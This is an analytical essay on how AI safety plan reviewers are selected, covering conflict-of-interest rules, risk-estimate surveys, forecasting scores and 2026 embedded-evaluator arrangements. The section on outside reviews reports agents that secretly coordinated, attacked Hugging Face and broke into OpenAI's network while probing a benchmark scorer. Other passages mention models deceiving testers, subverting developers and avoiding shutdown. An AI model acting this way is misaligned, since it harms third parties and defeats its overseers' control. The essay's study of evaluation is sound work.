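The US National Academies, whose expert committees advise the government on science, engineering and medicine, treat these four differently. Under their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), a person with strong views may join a committee if they remain open to changing their mind. The Academies may then need to add members with contrasting views. A person with a financial conflict of interest may not join, however open-minded they are.

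| What reviewers may share | How the Academies treat it | Example for a safety plan |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | Accept strong views, and balance them with others | Every reviewer thinks a catastrophe almost impossible |
| Conflicts of interest | Exclude the person, unless nobody else available has the expertise | A reviewer consults for the developer |
| Disciplines | Seek a mix that suits the question | Every reviewer is a machine learning engineer |
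| Past or non-financial ties | Require disclosure | Most reviewers used to work for the same campaigning charity |

The Academies count a stake as a conflict if the committee's work could affect it directly and predictably. The rule covers current jobs and consulting work as well as shares, and extends to the member's spouse and dependent children. Investments worth less than $15,000 do not count. Members must disclose ties that ended within the last five years, but these ties do not exclude anyone. They must also disclose ties to organisations that have taken a public position on the issue, and anything they have published that takes one.

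It makes sense to treat opinions and money differently. Other panel members can argue with an opinion, and evidence can change it, but a consultant's fee is a reason to be lenient whatever the evidence shows. Opposite opinions are also easier to find than opposite financial interests. Employees of two rival AI companies might both prefer lenient reviews, because each expects their own company to be reviewed next.

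The Academies have had trouble applying such rules. CSPI, a consumer watchdog, examined their committees before the present policy took effect and reported serious breaches of the rules on both conflicts and balance of views. The Academies replied that CSPI's definition of a conflict would have made it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. POGO (2021), a group that monitors the US government, complained about undisclosed conflicts on a committee on drug prices. Both groups campaign on these issues, but the cases show that a rule against conflicts works only if someone checks what members declare.

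A panel can also lean because of its members' training. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objects to the provisional membership of a committee on whether medical research still needs monkeys and other primates. Ten of the 13 members had used animals in research. Three of the committee's four questions were about the alternatives, but only three members had any expertise in them, and two of those members also used animals. The institute opposes much animal research, so it had its own reasons to object, but the count is easy to check. Even with no financial conflicts among the ten, the committee could lean towards the methods they had built careers on.

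AI has a similar problem, and it is less clear which disciplines belong on the panel. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* recounts that when the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, its head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Far more people work on the subject now, but reviewing a safety plan still requires knowledge of machine learning, computer security and often biology, and few people know all three.

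Funding ties are the easiest of the four to overlook. Under the Academies' rule, a member with a grant from a charity that campaigns on AI would have to disclose the grant, unless the charity awarded it on merit and did not restrict the research. Many grants probably fit that exception, so several reviewers could depend on the same funder without the public knowing.

IAP, an international body of science academies, decided against rigid standards, partly because the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest. That concern is fair in a small field, and it justifies allowing exceptions openly, as the National Academies do, but it doesn't justify going without a rule.

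### Where the middle is

Whether a reviewer counts as an alarmist depends on the comparison group. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people attending an event at Harvard University, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put it to 241 language models from 33 developers.

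The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked about narrower outcomes. In 2022 it ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the median forecasts. The institute's latest expert figures are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

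| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (average 16.2%) |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Almost the same | 40–60% |
| Language models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

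A reviewer's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of disaster would be twice the researchers' median but well below their average, which a minority of very high answers pulls up. It would be about 26 times the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022 and far below the Harvard audience's. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ. The Harvard audience was also self-selected, since people who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already.

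The definition of harm affects a panel's risk estimates as much as the choice of people does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions in place, they gave five of the risks more than 10 per cent. Their threshold for catastrophe was far lower than extinction, for example a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could agree with all of these estimates.

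The public's position is harder to place on a single scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 and the median member of the public 35. Yet only 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. A panel that mirrored the public would therefore be less worried than experts about a large AI-driven disaster but more pessimistic about AI in general. Its members would also want to discuss AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), based on survey experiments with 10,800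 people, found that respondents were much more concerned about these harms than about existential ones.

It is hard to define the middle from published evidence instead of polls, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The evidence consists of tests, smaller incidents and arguments, and how much these should change someone's estimate depends partly on the prior that the evidence was supposed to replace. The language models are a possible shortcut, since developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Their answers were close together, with the middle 90 per cent between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because models trained on similar text tend to repeat the same errors.

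The best reference group depends on what the panel has to decide. Experts and skilled forecasters are the better reference group for judging how likely a safeguard is to fail, but the people who would bear the risk have at least as strong a claim when the question is how much risk is acceptable. An organiser who uses the researchers' median for both questions makes a value judgement about acceptable risk without noticing it.

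### The charge of false balance

*False balance* means giving two sides equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one, as broadcasters did when they paired a climate scientist with someone who denied that the climate was warming. Critics on either side of the AI debate could object that a mixed panel does this. Some think warnings of extinction already get too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk purely hypothetical. People who expect a catastrophe could argue that a company's optimists do not deserve half the seats.

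The objection is right about questions that the evidence has answered. If repeated tests show that a model can write working malware, a panel does not need a member who denies it. But the comparison with climate science fails for the larger question of catastrophic risk, because climate scientists had reached broad agreement and AI researchers have not. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, so neither they nor the rest are a fringe.

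Balance requires that no group of members with similar priors can settle the verdict alone. The groups need not be equal in size, and a panel can meet this condition with one or two members from each extreme and most from in between. The proportions are still a matter of judgment, so an organiser who wanted a particular answer could choose them to favour it without making that obvious.

*Big bang, low bar* adds a reason to hear unlikely warnings: the worse the possible outcome, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. Some critics fear that such warnings draw attention away from present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect when they showed people headlines about catastrophic risk. Their participants were reading news, however, and a panel with six weeks to review a plan has less attention to spare, so if its members spend five weeks on extinction,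 they will neglect the plan's provisions on fraud.

### Delay and disaster

The possible scale of the harm can also seem to justify stacking a panel with alarmists, because an unnecessary delay costs money while a missed catastrophe could kill millions of people. Analysts made much the same argument for worst-case estimates of Soviet forces.

The argument is easier to assess with symbols. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model causes a certain harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *D* the cost of delaying release until the developer has removed the danger. Releasing the model now carries an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Delay is worth its cost when

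p × H > D, or p > D/H

If a delay costs $2 billion and the harm would cost $1 trillion, D/H is 0.2 per cent. A careful government should then delay even if it thinks the harm very unlikely, as long as it puts the chance above 0.2 per cent. If the harm would cost only $100 billion, the threshold is 2 per cent. If the delay would remove only a quarter of the danger, the two thresholds rise to 0.8 and 8 per cent.

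A large *H* therefore lowers the threshold for *p*, but it is no reason to raise *p* itself, because the threshold already takes the size of the harm into account. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 0.05 per cent, but reports 0.5 per cent to be on the safe side, counts the harm twice. In the trillion-dollar example, that reviewer would have the government spend $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. Carver had a related objection to worst cases without probabilities.

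Padding the estimate can even increase the danger. Delay may have risks of its own, for instance if a less careful developer gets ahead in the meantime. If *q* is the chance that the delay itself leads to a harm of the same size, delay is worthwhile only when

p − q > D/H

When the harm is enormous, D/H is close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether *p* is larger than *q*. Inflating *p* leads to the wrong choice whenever *q* is actually larger. Alarmists and boosters often disagree about *q* more than they realise, because *q* depends on what competitors and foreign governments would do.

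Very large values of *H* create another problem. If someone may claim any harm, however vast, a tiny probability is enough to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes three checks before anyone acts on the product of probability and harm: a minimum probability, a maximum impact, and a search for other dangers whose product is as large. The same article criticises physicists at CERN for arguing that an experiment was safe enough simply because the probability of disaster was small. A reviewer needs estimates of both the probability and the harm to reach a verdict.

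The choice of reviewers matters most when the threshold falls between their estimates of the chance of harm. At a D/H of 0.2 per cent, two reviewers who put that chance at 1 and 50 per cent would both vote to delay, but at 10 per cent they would disagree. One sceptical forecaster told the Forecasting Research Institute that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. That is true of precautions with a low enough threshold, but not of every precaution.

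### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

If evidence and discussion quickly led reviewers to agree, their priors would matter much less. The institute tested this in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters still disagreeing widely. It recruited 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

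The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier forecasting tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of the concerned group, and others came through the wider effective altruism movement, so the group shared ties as well as a view of the risk.

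The sceptics read essays by Karnofsky on the case for concern. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp and tried to summarise that person's position. The camps also debated on an online forum and proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that would change their forecasts if they happened by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

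| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the concerned camp. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not to anything the sceptics had told them. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well.

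The best crux the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report before 2030 that a model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a report would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the concerned. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Otherwise, the concerned most wanted to know about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics most wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

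The two camps disagreed largely about timing. Both thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to surpass people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance of severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 per cent chance. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned participants expected this in 2045.

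The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study shows little about how people near the middle would behave. A panel reviewing one safety plan would also have a narrower question than the fate of humanity by 2100, and more direct evidence. But if eight weeks of moderated discussion changed people's views so little, organisers should not expect a mixed panel to reach agreement through discussion.

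### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute now follows a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it first surveyed in the summer of 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveying the same people repeatedly can help separate real changes of mind from noise. A shift between one-off surveys may only mean that different people answered.

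In the first survey and again in April and May 2026, panelists estimated how much AI would change society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. Nobody had arranged for them to argue with each other, so the most likely cause is what they had seen AI systems do between the surveys.

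Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. The institute asked when a model would complete, with an 80 per cent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. Superforecasters also gave a higher chance of a major harmful event by 2050. The panel's members are not the same people as the contestants of 2022, so the comparison with 2022 is loose, but an organiser who assumes that any superforecaster is a sceptic could now be wrong.

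The survey of May and June 2026 also suggests that much of the disagreement about harm is about speed. The median expert gives a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if it develops slowly, and a 5 per cent chance if it develops rapidly. Two reviewers may therefore give the same figure for harm because one expects rapid progress that people will manage well and the other expects slow progress that people will manage badly. They would judge a plan's safeguards quite differently.

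### Measuring a reviewer's prior

Most ways of choosing reviewers depend on reputation. Pipes's team was "known" for its somber view, and nobody recorded the probabilities its members would have given. An organiser could instead ask candidates to write down probabilities for specific events before they see the plan.

A panel's questions need careful wording. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median probabilities of 5 or 10 per cent depending on which of three versions of the extinction question they received, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Even professional pollsters of experts make mistakes. After the institute announced its new panel in *Introducing LEAP*, a critic objected that it had presented answers to a question about scenarios for 2030 as probabilities, and the institute revised the report. Good questions name an event, a date and the evidence that will decide the answer.

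The organiser should also ask for conditional probabilities: what would you think if this test failed, and what if it passed? The answers show how open a candidate is, which the National Academies' rule requires but gives no way to measure. Rosenberg and colleagues offer an example. A forecaster starts at 25 per cent and gives a 20 per cent chance to some event that would lower the figure to 6.2. If the event does not happen, the figure rises to 29.7. These numbers are consistent, because the two possible figures average out to the starting one:

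0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

A candidate whose risk estimate would stay at 25 per cent whether or not a given event happened has ruled out learning anything from that event. A candidate whose estimate would stay the same after every event on a long list is probably not open enough to serve on the panel, whether the estimate is high or low.

Scored forecasts test how accurate a candidate's probabilities are. The simplest measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Only questions that resolve within a year or two are useful for choosing a panel.

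The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four measures an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For one of these, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. But the experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

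The more worried group therefore did better on AI progress, but underestimating progress does not necessarily mean underestimating danger. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. An organiser could choose the better forecasters without favouring either camp, but could not use their scores to decide which camp is right about 2100. Experts may still be underestimating progress. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel to predict the longest software task, measured in a human expert's time, that the best model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

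Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to turn such tests into weights. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the organiser knows and the expert does not. For each question the expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45 per cent in each of the two ranges between the numbers, and 5 per cent above the highest.

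Suppose that two reviewers answer ten questions each:

| | Below the lowest number | Lower middle range | Upper middle range | Above the highest number | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Reviewer A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Reviewer B was overconfident, since four of ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained about nine. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that an expert cannot score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. Even if B's ranges were narrow enough to give B twice A's information score, A would still have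 about four times B's weight.

For a safety plan, the test questions could come from unpublished results, such as how often an earlier model complied with a set of harmful requests. The method would then suit estimates of similar quantities, like the failure rate of a new filter. It is much less suited to estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because no organiser has a set of past catastrophes to ask about. Cooke's weights can also concentrate on one or two experts, who could then decide the verdict alone. An organiser who wanted balance could use the weights for the measurable parts of a plan and keep equal votes for the rest.

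### Gaming and labels

Once candidates know that seats depend partly on their priors, some will misreport them. A booster who wanted to pass for a moderate could claim to put the risk at 5 per cent, then vote as if it were zero. If the organiser planned to average the reviewers' estimates, others might exaggerate theirs to move the average their way.

Scoring forecasts discourages candidates from misreporting their beliefs when the questions resolve soon. A candidate who believes an event has a 20 per cent chance gets an expected Brier score of 0.16 by reporting 20 per cent and 0.1825 by reporting 5 per cent, where lower is better. The penalty is small, and a candidate may accept it to get a seat. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward or punish the person who made it. An organiser can compare a candidate's private numbers with their earlier publications, which the National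 Academies already make members disclose, and can ask for the numbers before announcing how they will affect who gets a seat.

Candidates can also use a question's wording to avoid being judged wrong. The institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the company had already released them. A reviewer could claim that such a case made a forecast right or wrong, so the organiser has to fix the wording in advance.

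Another problem is that labels can mislead. Many of the institute's "sceptics" described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one of them called even a 1 per cent risk high. *Why They Disagree*, a study of the debate between "doomers" and "boomers" on a popular podcast, separates their disagreements into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Two people may share a label even though one thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely and the other thinks it likely but not worth much sacrifice to prevent. Seating both would make the panel look stacked but would give it two quite different arguments. Labels also invite people to discount good advice from someone in the other camp, a reaction that Marks and colleagues observed.

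An organiser does better to record each candidate's probability estimates for several specific harms than to sort candidates into alarmists and boosters. A biologist may put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 10 per cent and the chance that a model escapes human control at 0.1 per cent. That biologist would tilt a panel towards alarm on a plan about biological weapons and away from it on a plan about autonomous agents.

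## How reviewers of AI safety plans are chosen now

As of December 2026, AI developers usually pick the people who review their safety work. Governments run a few testing institutes, and two international projects have expert panels, but those panels work on general reports about AI and do not judge individual companies' plans. The written criteria for choosing reviewers mostly concern expertise, money and the protection of secrets, and seldom mention what a reviewer already thinks about the danger.

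### Reviewers whom developers invite

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. OpenAI chooses which outside experts to invite to test its models, and the experts can decline. Their results confirm or add to the company's own evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research do much of this work. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Apollo looks for models that deceive their developers, and Redwood studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer. All three start from the possibility of a model escaping control, so a company that invites them will probably get reviewers who take that risk seriously.

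The terms of an invitation also affect who accepts it. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. An evaluator that refused to let a company approve its findings could not have done that review, however well qualified.

The most important outside review so far followed an attack in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark, agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood were assessing the models' behaviour, and that other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were checking what the agents had done inside its own network and elsewhere. OpenAI had itself approached METR and Redwood,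 according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of the review. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. The reviewers first had two days on the premises. After they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in the transcripts, the company invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

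METR gives no criterion for OpenAI's choice of reviewers. Competence may explain it, since METR's list of posts dates its guide to investigating such incidents to 28 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement. But the team leaned towards concern about AI takeover. Cotra had worked for years at Open Philanthropy, and she argued in a 2022 essay that the easiest route to very powerful AI would probably end in an AI takeover. Greenblatt does research on the assumption that a model may be plotting against its developer. None of the three was publicly known as a sceptic about such risks.

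The reviewers' prior views probably made little difference to the main findings. They counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that joined the attack, and a sceptic with the same data would have got similar numbers. Prior views could matter more to their account of the agents' motives. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they considered often unreliable, to read much of the some 1,300 long transcripts, so what they chose to search for affected what they found. A reviewer with different prior views might have searched for other things.

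### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives some of the few written criteria in this field. Evaluators need expertise in assessing the most advanced models and must understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to have accepted its training. They also need to be independent, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

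The first criterion may favour some opinions about AI risk in practice, though neither criterion concerns such opinions. People who think deceptive models are a real danger are more likely to have studied how models deceive their testers. A sceptic can know that research well and still think it unimportant, but there are probably fewer such sceptics. The organisers of the 1976 exercise had a similar difficulty deciding what counted as expertise on Soviet objectives.

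In October Anthropic embedded six employees of the AI evaluator METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR keeps the embedded team separate from its other staff.

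Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, with METR alone at the top, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without permission. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic therefore chooses its evaluators and decides which of them can criticise it publicly without permission.

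Before it announced METR as a reviewer, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture in September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

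The firm may meet Anthropic's own criterion, because with yearly revenue of around $70 billion it hardly depends on one AI company. But it still has something to lose by offending a business partner, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has said that a shared fund or government money would be better, and that no standards exist yet for such arrangements. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

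### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

Transluce has disclosed the most about selection. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce staff member in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for assessors.

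A company has good reasons to screen people who will read its secrets. The CIA also vetted Pipes's candidates, and did not always give its reasons. Transluce's agreement at least lists the grounds for screening, which do not include opinions. But "confidentiality" is a vague term, and a company could use it to reject a researcher who had been an outspoken critic.

OpenAI comes closest to considering viewpoint when it says it wants an ecosystem of assessors with "diverse expertise and approaches", in an announcement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four firms do use different methods. Goodfire looks inside the models, Transluce examines OpenAI's own tests, Apollo searches for signs that models are undermining their developers, and METR studies the largest training run of its kind that OpenAI has done. Using different methods makes it less likely that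 all four will miss the same problem, but it doesn't show whether the assessors have different priors.

OpenAI has more control over whom some assessors can interview. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo can suggest names. Even a balanced team could reach a biased conclusion if the company chose whom it interviewed.

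Employees may also choose not to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

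Apollo's assignment is better designed than Team B's in one respect, since Apollo will test claims that could turn out true or false, while Team B looked only for a greater threat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The weakness of this method is that it does not test for dangers about which the developer has made no claim.

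### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, as quoted by Formosa Deportiva, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company picks its own partner, and no outsider has to approve the choice.

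The only criteria in that phrase are "independent" and "external", which companies can interpret differently. Accenture is external to Anthropic but does business with it. Goodfire is external to OpenAI, but the main audience for its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. The accord also left open who should pay the evaluators, how much they should see and whom they should report to. OpenAI has since cited its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

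### Government institutes and new laws

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. Officials hire the staff, so developers cannot pick the testers. But testing before a model's release depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked an institute could withhold access. British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit after fair and open competition, which leaves no obvious place to screen applicants for their opinions about AI.

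Governments have nevertheless appointed people with well-known opinions to lead these bodies. Ian Hogarth became the first chair of the British one in June 2023, two months after he published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of safety at the American institute. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and had put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five. A month before his appointment, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to it.

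Both men were well qualified, and neither appointment shows that the institutes' tests were slanted. But in June 2025 the next administration's Commerce Department renamed the American institute, removing the word "safety". When the government appoints reviewers, the developer doesn't choose them, but their views can depend on who won the last election.

Developers that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have independent outside evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Before relying on the second exception, they must search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. Developers choose the evaluators themselves, from those who have expertise in the kind of risk and in testing models, have adequate information security,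 and are willing to protect commercial secrets.

A public call could bring in evaluators the developer does not already know. But the developer can go ahead without an outside evaluator if nobody qualifies, which gives it a possible reason to set its requirements for evaluators high.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the developer does not control the choice. These experts can include members of a scientific panel that the Commission selects. The Act requires panel members to have expertise and to be independent of AI developers. The Commission must also ensure fair representation by gender and geography, but the Act has no similar rule for opinions about risk.

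In 2025, California legislators proposed two other ways to regulate reviewers. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would have published information about them and let people report misconduct. A registry makes it easier to check an auditor's background, but whoever hires the auditor still makes the choice. Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, considering each organisation's independence from the industry. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. Neither bill had become law by the end of the year.

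Under McNerney's plan, the state would have chosen the certifiers, but developers would still have had a reason to apply to the most lenient one, since all of them would have offered the same legal protection. The attorney general would have had to watch for certifiers that attracted customers by being lenient, because a certifier could lower its standards after being designated.

### Two international panels

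The two best-known international panels on AI take nominations from a wider range of sources. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Secretary-General held an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and recommended 40. The Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

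The Secretary-General had to look for expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and balance by geography and gender. No more than two of the 40 members could share a nationality or an affiliation, so the panel has at least 20 nationalities. UN employees could not serve, and members have to disclose conflicts of interest. The rules don't cover opinions about AI's dangers, so a panel whose members all thought catastrophe likely, or all thought it absurd, could satisfy them. An open call makes such a panel less likely to arise by chance, but one office still made the shortlist.

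The International AI Safety Report, which summarises the research on AI risks, has a different system. Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the report after a summit of governments in 2023. About 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the expert writers have the final say over the content.

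Nobody can easily stack the advisory panel, because no nominator has more than a few seats. Governments that want to attract AI companies and governments that want to restrain them can each send someone who shares their view. But the advisers have no vote on the text and cannot force a change, and Bengio, who has the final say with his writers, is among the most prominent scientists warning of catastrophe. A review can therefore have a broad panel of advisers and a chair who starts with a strong view, so the panel's breadth doesn't show that the review is balanced.

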